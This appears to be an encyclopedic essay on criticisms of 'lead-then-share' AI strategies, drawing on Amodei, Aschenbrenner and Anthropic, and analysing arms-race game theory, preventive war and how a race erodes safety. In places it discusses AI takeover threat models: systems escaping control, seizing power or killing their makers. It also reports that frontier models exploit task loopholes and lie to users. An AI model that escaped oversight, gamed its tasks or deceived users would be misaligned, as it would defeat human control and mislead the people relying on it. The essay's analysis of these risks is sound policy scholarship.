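# Criticisms of lead-then-share AI strategies: arms races and disguised hegemony

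## What lead-then-share strategies propose

A lead-then-share strategy is a plan in which one country, or a group of allies, first gains a clear advantage in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and then offers other countries a share of the benefits, usually on conditions. Most of its proponents are American, and they include heads of AI companies, security strategists and some officials. In the most criticized versions, the United States and its democratic allies hold the lead and aim to keep China behind.

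Lead-then-share strategies start from a forecast that within a few years companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all of those tasks, might follow soon after. The first state to have such systems could use them to work on weapons, medicine and further AI research, so a modest head start might grow into military and economic dominance.

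Every plan described here also depends on a bottleneck in the supply of computing power ("compute"), or on something like it. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, need huge amounts of compute, and the specialised chips that supply it come from a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries. Since 2022 the US government has used export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, to keep the most advanced chips out of China.

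### The entente strategy

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known version of the idea in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the good that AI could do in medicine, mental health and economic growth, with a few paragraphs on geopolitics. He took the name "entente strategy" from a paper then forthcoming at RAND, an American research institute with long ties to the US military.

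Amodei thinks AI will inherently improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to think it will inherently favour democracy or peace, since it would also give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need to have the advantage when powerful AI arrives, so that they can set the terms on which it enters the world.

Amodei's "current guess" is that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply of chips, expand its AI systems quickly, and stop or slow its adversaries' purchases of chips and chipmaking machines. This advantage might be only temporary. While it lasted, the coalition would build "robust military superiority (the stick)" and at the same time offer the benefits of AI ("the carrot") to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American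 programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and accepting the offer than facing a stronger opponent.

The hoped-for result is an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and many people in the West believed, as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama did, that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei concedes that it had not, but suggests that this time democracies might turn their lead in AI into a lasting advantage.

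He also hopes AI will help bring political change inside autocracies. Democratic governments would use better AI to win what he calls the information war, perhaps by providing channels and AI services that autocrats cannot technically block, and AI would give dissidents expert advice on toppling dictators. He presents this as the free flow of information and says propaganda probably would not be necessary. An official in Beijing could still reasonably conclude that the strategy targets China's system of government as well as its army.

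Amodei acknowledges that the plan would require "extraordinarily wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick."

### How large a lead, and what it is for

The entente passage does not specify the length of the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already proposed a "healthy lead" of about two years in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

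One argument for seeking a lead is military. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, and he compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and by his figures it lost 292 people while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used.

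The other reason is safety. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. Aschenbrenner fears a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. A two-month lead over a rival would leave a country no time to deal with such a problem, but with a two-year lead it could "cash in" part of its advantage, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical moment or moving much of its compute to alignment research. In *The Project*, a later chapter, he predicts that the US government will take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, because he does not trust any start-up to protect the technology from spies or to command what would amount to a weapon.

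Aschenbrenner opposes agreeing on limits with China first because he thinks such a treaty would not hold. He argues that the arms control deals of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more would have gained little. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, either side could win through a secret crash programme, and both governments would know it. He would therefore negotiate only once it was clear that the United States was going to win.

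Anthropic's target is close to his. Its policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, sets out how the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. Anthropic estimated then that American models were at least several months ahead, but thought the gap should have been wider. It cites an analysis in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says the gap is narrower because Chinese developers get round their shortage of computing power by smuggling chips or renting them in foreign data centres, and by distillation, which here means using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and training their own models on them.

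The paper then describes two versions of the year 2028:

- In the first, Washington has closed both routes. American models are one to two years ahead and pulling away, so that an ability which appears in them in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. Democracies write the rules for AI, and the United States has leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.
- In the second, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, the Chinese state puts them to use faster than its rivals do, and cheap Chinese data centres spread abroad. Authoritarian governments shape the norms and automate repression.

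Anthropic draws three policy aims from the comparison: tighter enforcement of chip and equipment controls, including on foreign data centres; action against distillation; and promotion of American AI exports. Neither scenario includes an agreement between near-equals. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, but argues that they go best when the American lead is large, and that a close race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments afraid to regulate. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress in AI but still supported keeping the American lead.

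Anthropic and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether the AI contest will have an end. Aschenbrenner imagines a moment when it is plainly decided, and his offer to China depends on reaching that moment. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. This makes the timing of lead-then-share unclear, because it is hard to say when the leader in an endless contest would feel secure enough to start sharing.

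### What the leader would share, and on what terms

Benefit-sharing can mean giving other countries access to AI systems, compute, revenue or know-how. The plans differ a good deal in which of these they offer, to whom, and on what terms.

Amodei's 2024 essay first treats sharing the benefits of AI as a duty. He writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for poor countries. He hopes that perhaps half of the health gains from AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth across the developing world. He attaches no political condition to any of this. In the next part of the essay, on peace and governance, the coalition offers the benefits of AI in exchange for support. Amodei does not explain how the two passages fit together, so it is unclear whether a poor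 country that stayed neutral or sided with China would receive the new vaccines and miss only the most advanced models, or miss both.

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner describes the bargain in more detail. He proposes an inner alliance of Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, which would build superintelligence together. He models it on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States secretly pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He also proposes a wider offer to other countries, modelled on Atoms for Peace and on the treaty and inspection agency that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries that accepted would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the alliance would not use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments, and accept limits on uses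 that could be military as well as civilian. He would open this offer to non-democracies without asking them to reform.

Aschenbrenner would make China an offer last, once it could see that it had lost. He would guarantee not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI with it too, if it accepted rules on safety and non-proliferation. He proposes this partly because he fears Beijing could otherwise try to sabotage or attack the Western effort while it still had the chance. The guarantee is in tension with an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), where he names "whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives" among the things at stake.

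By June 2026, Amodei had set out six principles for his proposed coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would trade chips and chipmaking equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, and cooperate on the economic shocks that AI may cause. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit less natural partners that were ready to meet its standards. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs.

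Amodei's third principle, "Share AI's benefits", is narrower than its title suggests. Trade and regulatory policy would spread the economic gains faster "within the coalition". He mentions developing countries in only one sentence, where he writes that coordination could help bring them the benefits, and the example that follows is harmonising drug approvals. He promises no compute or revenue to countries outside the coalition. He wants membership to be as attractive as possible and "the costs of remaining outside it clear". Ideally, in his view, the whole world would join. If it didn't, democracies would be well placed to contain and outcompete the regimes that stay committed to repression.

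Anthropic's 2028 paper contains almost nothing about sharing. It treats other countries mainly as customers for American chips and models, and one purpose of selling to them is to deny Chinese suppliers a foothold. It mentions the Global South, the poorer or formerly colonised countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, as a market where those suppliers might win on price. The lead is meant to secure "favorable terms" with authoritarian states. Anthropic's statement on the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 followed much the same order. It put a democratic lead first and security risks second, and left it to governments to "eventually" enact a policy to ensure that everyone shares in the economic benefits. Anthropic specifies the lead it wants in months but gives no comparable figure for what anyone else would receive.

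### The terms of the dispute

Much of the argument over these plans draws on ideas from international relations. One is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. Both can end up in more danger, although neither wanted a conflict. For example, a chip ban that Washington regards as a precaution may look to Beijing like preparation for something worse.

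Hegemony is the dominance of one state or bloc over international rules, maintained by force, consent or both. The term applies whether or not those rules are good, so even a generous state or bloc can be a hegemon.

Conditionality means making aid or access depend on the recipient's policies or alignment. The condition may be a narrow safeguard, such as Aschenbrenner's limits on military uses, or it may be political, such as Amodei's 2024 requirement that countries support the coalition's strategy.

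The critics come from camps that agree on little else. AI safety researchers argue that an open bid for the lead provokes a race and makes it less cautious. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), calls the result a "suicide race" because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that talk of national survival helps bring about the dangerous world it describes. Some strategy scholars also object that an all-out race for AGI endangers the United States itself, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Chinese officials see a bid for hegemony. When Amodei's call for a slowdown still asked Washington to withhold chips from China, Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026)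 reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Critics from the Global South, and internationalists who would put AI under shared institutions, object that the plans exclude most of the world from the decisions and then offer it only conditional benefits. Defenders mainly reply that holding back would be worse, because an authoritarian state may then take the lead over democracies and use AI to make its rule permanent, a prospect Amodei finds "too terrible to contemplate".

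## The argument that seeking a lead provokes the race

Scholars of arms control have long warned that the security dilemma can turn one state's bid for a safe lead into a race. The warning applies to AI as long as neither side can be sure what the other would do with a lead and both think that coming second would be intolerable. It does not depend on Amodei or Aschenbrenner being insincere, or on China's leaders being peaceable.

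### Jervis on fear and racing

The argument usually starts from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article in which the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) retold Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the stag best, so nobody would leave out of greed. But a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave has good reason to leave first, and voicing the suspicion makes the others more likely to leave too.

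Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today will leave the group hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he trusts his companions. Similarly, a state that one surprise attack could destroy will react to the first ambiguous sign of danger, while a state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

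Jervis argues that the severity of the problem depends on whether attacking is easier than defending with the weapons of the day, and whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. If defence is easier and looks different, states can arm themselves without alarming anyone. If attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike, Jervis called the situation "doubly dangerous". Peaceful states then buy the same arms as aggressors, whoever moves first gains most, and waiting for clear evidence is too risky.

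AI, as advocates of a lead describe it, belongs in that worst category. The same data centre, and perhaps the same model, can design drugs or look for flaws in a rival's military networks, so outsiders cannot easily tell a defensive programme from an offensive one. And if a lead of a few years could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner says, the attacker has the advantage.

Jervis also explained how a government can worsen tensions even when it knows its own arms are defensive. It tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes any objection as proof of bad intent. He quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson used a Biblical line to answer countries that felt targeted by the treaty: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

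This is the spiral model, in which threats meant to make a frightened state back down lead it to arm instead. Defenders of a lead rely on the opposite account, the deterrence model, in which the mistake is to make concessions to an ambitious state that takes them as weakness. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both models a government misjudges its rival, expects its policy to win compliance, and gets a war. Jervis thought neither model was always right. He believed that British leaders in the 1930s, who had learned from the First World War to fear spirals, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and so "helped destroy Europe."

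Amodei hopes that isolated adversaries will give up, and Anthropic prefers to hold talks from a large lead. Both positions assume that strength will produce compliance, as it should with an ambitious rival under the deterrence model. If Beijing is mainly frightened, the same strength could produce a crash programme. Where defensive and offensive preparations look alike, Washington cannot tell whether Beijing is ambitious or frightened from what it builds.

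Better communication might not help much either. A second set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes uses the term "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and distinguishes these from tragic spirals, which arise from real competition for security. The AI case could easily be a tragic spiral. If a lead would let its holder disarm everyone else, Beijing would be right to fear an American lead, and reassurance about current American intentions would not remove that fear.

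### A game with numbers

A simple game shows how much depends on the danger of the race itself. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 4 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and get 1, although both would have got 4 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who call the AI race inevitable usually have something like it in mind.

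Now suppose that any race, whether one state runs in it or two, carries a chance *c* of a catastrophe worth −10 to both sides. A lone racer gets 5 if things go well and −10 if they do not, which averages out at 5 − 15*c*. The other payoffs change in the same way:

| What the state and its rival do | No catastrophe risk | Risk *c* | *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The state races, the rival holds back | 5 | 5 − 15*c* | 2 |
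| Both race | 1 | 1 − 11*c* | −1.2 |
| The state holds back, the rival races | 0 | −10*c* | −2 |

Once *c* is above 1/15, or about 6.7%, racing alone pays less than joint restraint. A state that is sure its rival will hold back now wants to do the same, but it still wants to race if it is sure its rival will, since 1 − 11*c* is larger than −10*c* for any *c* below 1. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Jervis's stag hunt is a game of this kind.

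A government can do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. If *c* = 0.2 and the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2*p* − 1.2(1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

The payoffs are invented, though, and the 29% depends heavily on the assumption that falling behind (0) is much better than catastrophe (−10). A government that thinks domination by its rival would be just as bad as catastrophe is like Jervis's starving hunter, and needs to be about 81% confident that its rival will hold back before holding back is the better choice. If racing alone is worth 8 instead of 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, even with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Both governments also have to believe in the risk. One that puts *c* at 2% will race whatever the other does,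 and its rival, knowing this, will race too.

Aschenbrenner, who wants a lead partly to spend some of it on safety, would dispute the assumption that one state racing alone is as dangerous as two racing each other. Suppose he is right, and the risk is 5% when one state races and 20% when both do. Racing alone is now worth 4.25, slightly more than joint restraint. But a state whose rival is already racing does better to stay out, at −0.5, than to join in, at −1.2. Game theorists call this Chicken, and it fairly describes what lead-then-share strategists hope will happen, with the leader going ahead and the rival sensibly giving way. But in Chicken, as Jervis notes, each side tries to win by convincing the other that it will not back down. The payoffs do not require China to be the side that backs down.

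### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive an assurance game from the racers' own premises. The title refers to the wartime atomic bomb project, which a US congressional commission had just proposed as a model for reaching AGI first. They ask what else must be true if the case for racing is right, without arguing that superintelligence is coming or estimating how dangerous it would be.

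They say that case depends on two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which must include the power to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first.

If Beijing holds those beliefs, it will see an American project as a threat to its existence and may want to attack it while it still can. Cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories might be enough to remove the American lead without a general nuclear war, and Beijing might judge that it could keep such a fight limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly went to war.

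They see three ways in which Washington could race without a serious risk of this, and reject them all:

- China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do. But then Washington would have no rival to race against.
- Washington might hide how far it had got. But a project of that size would show up in its power use, construction and supply chains, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
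- China might think it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be close, and the safety margin that was supposed to justify the lead would be gone.

Espionage poses another dilemma for the United States. If Chinese spies can steal American research, the US lead shrinks, but if they cannot, China will be more tempted to attack.

The same beliefs imply that loss of control is more likely and more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army could also kill its makers if it escaped their control. It would probably also have to improve extremely fast, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. That speed would leave researchers too little time to develop ways of controlling it.

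Even if Washington avoids war and the system stays under control, whoever commands it, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China. A coup would be far easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. A race makes this worse because the project has to be quick and secret, which leaves the public no say in how it is run.

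Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. Because joint restraint is worth so much more than racing in cases like this, they think inspections "could be far from perfect". If the advantage of joint restraint were smaller, inspections would have to be much better.

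They also give an example in which a rational state does race. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, and thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%.

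The argument is stronger against some plans than others. Aschenbrenner holds the first belief, so he has to answer every step. Anthropic doesn't expect the race to have a finish line, so it can say that it never accepted that belief. Katzke and Futerman allow for this reply when they distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage. But the prospect of a decisive advantage is the strongest reason for urgency, so anyone who rejects it has a weaker case for moving fast.

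### War by miscalculation

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that anyone would attack on purpose. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to picture either nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The authors think a preventive attack would be most likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems had begun improving themselves very rapidly.

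They describe other ways a war could start by mistake. Governments can count missiles and planes by satellite, but nobody can count AI capabilities that way, and the tests researchers use to measure them are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would probably win. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

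A race would also speed up military AI, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and his co-authors worry that some governments would let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several have given assurances that they will not, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision, and a weaker state that was falling behind might find the idea attractive. Governments might also fear that AI could find their hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers, leaving them unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's efforts to find these weapons. They answer that even an unfounded fear can make a government quick to launch.

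Aschenbrenner's plan is to win first and negotiate afterwards. Rendall and colleagues point out that this requires China to do nothing while the United States builds superintelligence. The United States must then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it without intolerable losses. The United States must also want those rules, and they note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to achieve global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

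### How a bid for the lead changes the odds

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, makes a different argument against racing. It lists five routes to catastrophe: AI systems with the wrong goals seize power, people misuse obedient ones, a rival starts a preventive war, a series of disruptions wears society down until it collapses, or people gradually hand over control under competitive pressure. Solving alignment deals only with the first. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take more time than a race allows.

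Critics also doubt that a lead is worth as much as the racers think. AI progress may be continuous enough that no single step would let a state dominate a rival one step behind. For that, it might need to be at, say, level 30 while its rival was at level 15. A lead that large is hard to keep when the rival can steal models, learn from their outputs or sabotage data centres.

The paper shows the effect of its arguments in a series of payoff tables. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma and lowers the value of a joint race because of the added dangers, but racing is still the dominant strategy. It then lowers the lone winner's payoff from 4 to 3, equal to that of joint restraint, because the decisive advantage is doubtful. Finally, it raises the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would bring benefits of its own, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The conclusion therefore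 depends on a smaller payoff for winning alone and a larger one for cooperating. If a reader accepts only that a joint race is dangerous, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. The earlier game had a different result because the lone racer also ran the risk.

The critics' most important point against lead-then-share strategies is that a state that races can change its rival's choice by convincing it that restraint is hopeless. For example, in the earlier game with a 20% risk, Beijing does best by holding back if it puts the chance of American restraint at 40%. If a declared American bid for the lead cuts that estimate to 20%, Beijing does best by racing, and Washington can then point to the Chinese programme as proof that it was right to seek the lead.

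### When a pause is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) presents a fuller model. Two states each choose to race, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or to pause for maximum safety, which removes the risk but slows them down. The 15% is the paper's estimate from surveys of AI researchers. The model varies how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the contest is, and *C*, the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of winning safely. *C* = 2 means that the harm would be twice as large as the benefit.

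Take two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty. Racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give three ranges:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. The authors call this world "Preemption".
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause. This is the assurance game, which they call "Trust".
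- Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, a world they call "Safe Harmony".

If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. So when a government tells the world that AI is a winner-takes-all contest it is certain to win, it is describing the conditions under which a pause is hardest.

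The model's results on leads do not wholly favour the critics. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, it will pause too, however small *C* is. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a state with a comfortable lead can be cautious. But the state behind now has more to gain from sprinting and will not join a pause unless *C* is above about 3.6. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome labelled "Subversion" in the paper. Above 3.6 both pause, and they no longer need to trust each other to do so. A large lead therefore makes a joint pause more secure if both governments are very afraid of losing control, but rules it out if they are only moderately afraid.

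The "pause" in this model is closer to a slow, careful contest than to the moratorium it is meant to represent, because one of the two paused states still wins safely in the end. The model also assumes that both governments face the same known value of *C* and that the contest ends as soon as one of them succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states would have different beliefs, and that a loser might go on to build its own system.

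They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this official activity dates from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence of how the current American government sees the risk. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Dung is an author of this paper and the two discussed before it, so the three papers' conclusions are not independent.

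### The replies

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepts that a race could be ruinous but argues that states will race anyway. It places Washington and Beijing in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The article argues that a rational government will accept the risk of extinction because everyone shares that risk but only the winner gets the benefits.

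This reasoning works for a state that is sure its rival will race, because that state faces much of the danger whatever it does. It is weaker for a state whose own restraint might prevent the race. If the chance of catastrophe were 50%, racing alone in the earlier game would be better than joint restraint, which is worth 4, only if the state valued victory at more than 18. The article in effect assumes a prize that large, since it treats the winner's supremacy as almost total and defeat as the loss of sovereignty.

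Another reply is that nobody can observe restraint, which is partly why Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and that whistleblowers, auditors and devices built into chips could provide further checks. They accept that inspections strict enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets, which is one reason arms control is rare. But they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

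That looks like the weakest step in their case. Companies train general-purpose models to sell, and the next commercial model may also be the next step towards superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Rendall and his co-authors expect that in the long run developers will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that relies on monitoring large data centres may therefore stop working after some years.

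The hardest objection for the critics to answer is that a state loses by waiting if its rival is going to race. This is true in an assurance game, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because deterrence and offers of cooperation can change what the rival does. But enough doubt that the rival will hold back can also justify racing, and the worse a government thinks second place would be, the less doubt it needs.

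A defender could also say that a lead makes waiting possible. Jervis would agree up to a point, since he thought that states with a margin of safety could risk trusting others. But he added that when a state is safe because it is more powerful than everyone else, it can also exploit them, so they arm. He thought a state was best placed when it would not suffer greatly if others cheated, yet could not use its security to menace them. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead does not meet the second condition, because he wants it partly for its military power, but better defences against AI-enabled attacks might.

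## The argument that a national race erodes caution

Many safety researchers think a race for AI would make developers less careful, even if it never led to war. Max Tegmark gave a stark version of this argument in *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei. He wrote that an arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, whereas both sides lose a "suicide race" if either one finishes, because the prize is a machine that nobody can control.

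### Why the winner would lose too

The argument depends on whether companies build AGI before anyone works out how to control it, which Tegmark thinks is likely. He noted that forecasts of the time until AGI had shrunk from decades to years, but he argued that AGI in 2045 would be just as dangerous if working out how to control it took until 2060.

Tegmark's research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, but he did not expect a solution in time. He says most of what companies call alignment trains language models not to say harmful things but does not change their goals, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, code tools and other software, and thought research on controlling such systems had barely begun. He challenged anyone with a plan to publish it. He argued that protecting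 trade secrets was no reason for a company to withhold one, because if it lost the race it would much rather its rival's AGI were under control.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) started from the same premise a year later in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development. They point out that developers had not solved much easier problems: users could still trick frontier models into producing forbidden material, and the models still exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users. These failures are a reason to doubt that control will come in time, but they don't prove that it will come too late.

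In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that the odds are fixed. He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a race need not end badly for its winner. But his argument also supports the critics, because it implies that anything that makes developers less careful makes AI more dangerous.

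### Tool AI and its critics

Tegmark proposes replacing the entente strategy with full-speed development of "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He has in mind systems for medical research, self-driving cars and personal tutoring. Each government would set safety standards for AI as it does for drugs and aircraft, with stricter rules for more dangerous products. For the most dangerous, companies would have to quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. AGI could not pass such a test today, so it would stay off the market until someone showed how to control it. The rules would also cover its development, since an uncontrollable system could do harm before anyone sold it.

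Tegmark thinks Washington and Beijing would each adopt AI rules without a treaty, because neither government wants a domestic company to build something that could overthrow it. The two could then align their rules and jointly "strong-arm" other countries into following them. Countries that object to the entente strategy because it excludes them might object to this as well.

Among the objections from readers of the essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, was that if tool AI just means AI that people can control, then "build tool AI" means "build AI safely", which everyone already wanted. It is easy to show that people can control a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but much harder to show this for a general assistant, which is what most customers want. One reader asked whether o1, then OpenAI's new reasoning model, would count as tool AI. Excluding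 such models would give up much of what makes AI valuable, but if they were allowed, someone could use one to help build a system that nobody can control. Tegmark answered that companies should bear the burden of proof, and that sensible standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants but allow limited ones, though he did not say where the line between them would be.

Other readers doubted that self-interest would be enough to restrain governments. They argued that a government that feared domination by its rival might still gamble, and that it could impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its army. Tegmark responded to similar doubts by saying that leaders did not yet understand the payoffs, which he blamed on a disinformation campaign like those of the tobacco industry.

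His answer works best if disaster is close to certain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game with the same three ranges as the model by Roussel and colleagues. Two developers both cut corners if the risk of ruin from doing so is below about 51%, and both stay safe if it is above about 92%. In between, they can settle on either outcome. The percentages depend on the game's payoffs, but they give an idea of how literally governments would have to take the word "suicide" before they stopped without an agreement.

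One reader pointed out that fear could even speed up the race. Some people believe they could build AGI in a sealed laboratory, measure how dangerous it is, and then decide what to do. Telling them AGI is more dangerous than they thought gives them more reason to get it before their enemies do, unless they also come to believe it would escape.

One reader agreed with most of the essay but thought AGI was "not clearly a suicide race", because there were decent plans for aligning AI systems built around language models. Most critics' argument against racing requires only that a race makes disaster more likely, not that it is suicidal.

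### How hurry turns into risk

The simplest reason is that a race leaves less time to study AI models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of AI development. Researchers would then have half as long to study the models at each level of capability before stronger ones replaced them. They would learn less at each level, and so know less by the time models reached dangerous levels.

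A race also moves people and chips from safety research to building more capable systems. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI never kept the promise. OpenAI was competing with other companies, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what a race between states would do.

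Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to increase secrecy, making it much harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety and leaving the public unable to judge the risks. Tegmark's remark about trade secrets suggests that this need not happen, since even the loser of a race would want the winner to have good safety methods. But a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon, so a government may still want to keep the method from rival countries.

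Finally, a race gives companies and officials an argument against regulation, and critics can cite public examples. OpenAI has argued that certain rules, such as those on copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances against China. The Trump administration has also cited the danger of losing ground to competitors.

Resistance to regulation makes safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the most capable system stays within the range its developer knows how to handle. Much of today's safety research consists of tests that detect when a system is about to leave that range, which helps only if someone can then stop development.

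Defenders of speed reply that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier. Researchers learn more from stronger models, and future models may do much of the research themselves, as both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have planned. If so, slowing AI would also slow alignment. This is a serious answer to the argument about time, but it makes the argument about resources more important. AI systems can do alignment research only if their owners give them the chips to do it, and a company or country in a close race will want those chips to build the next model.

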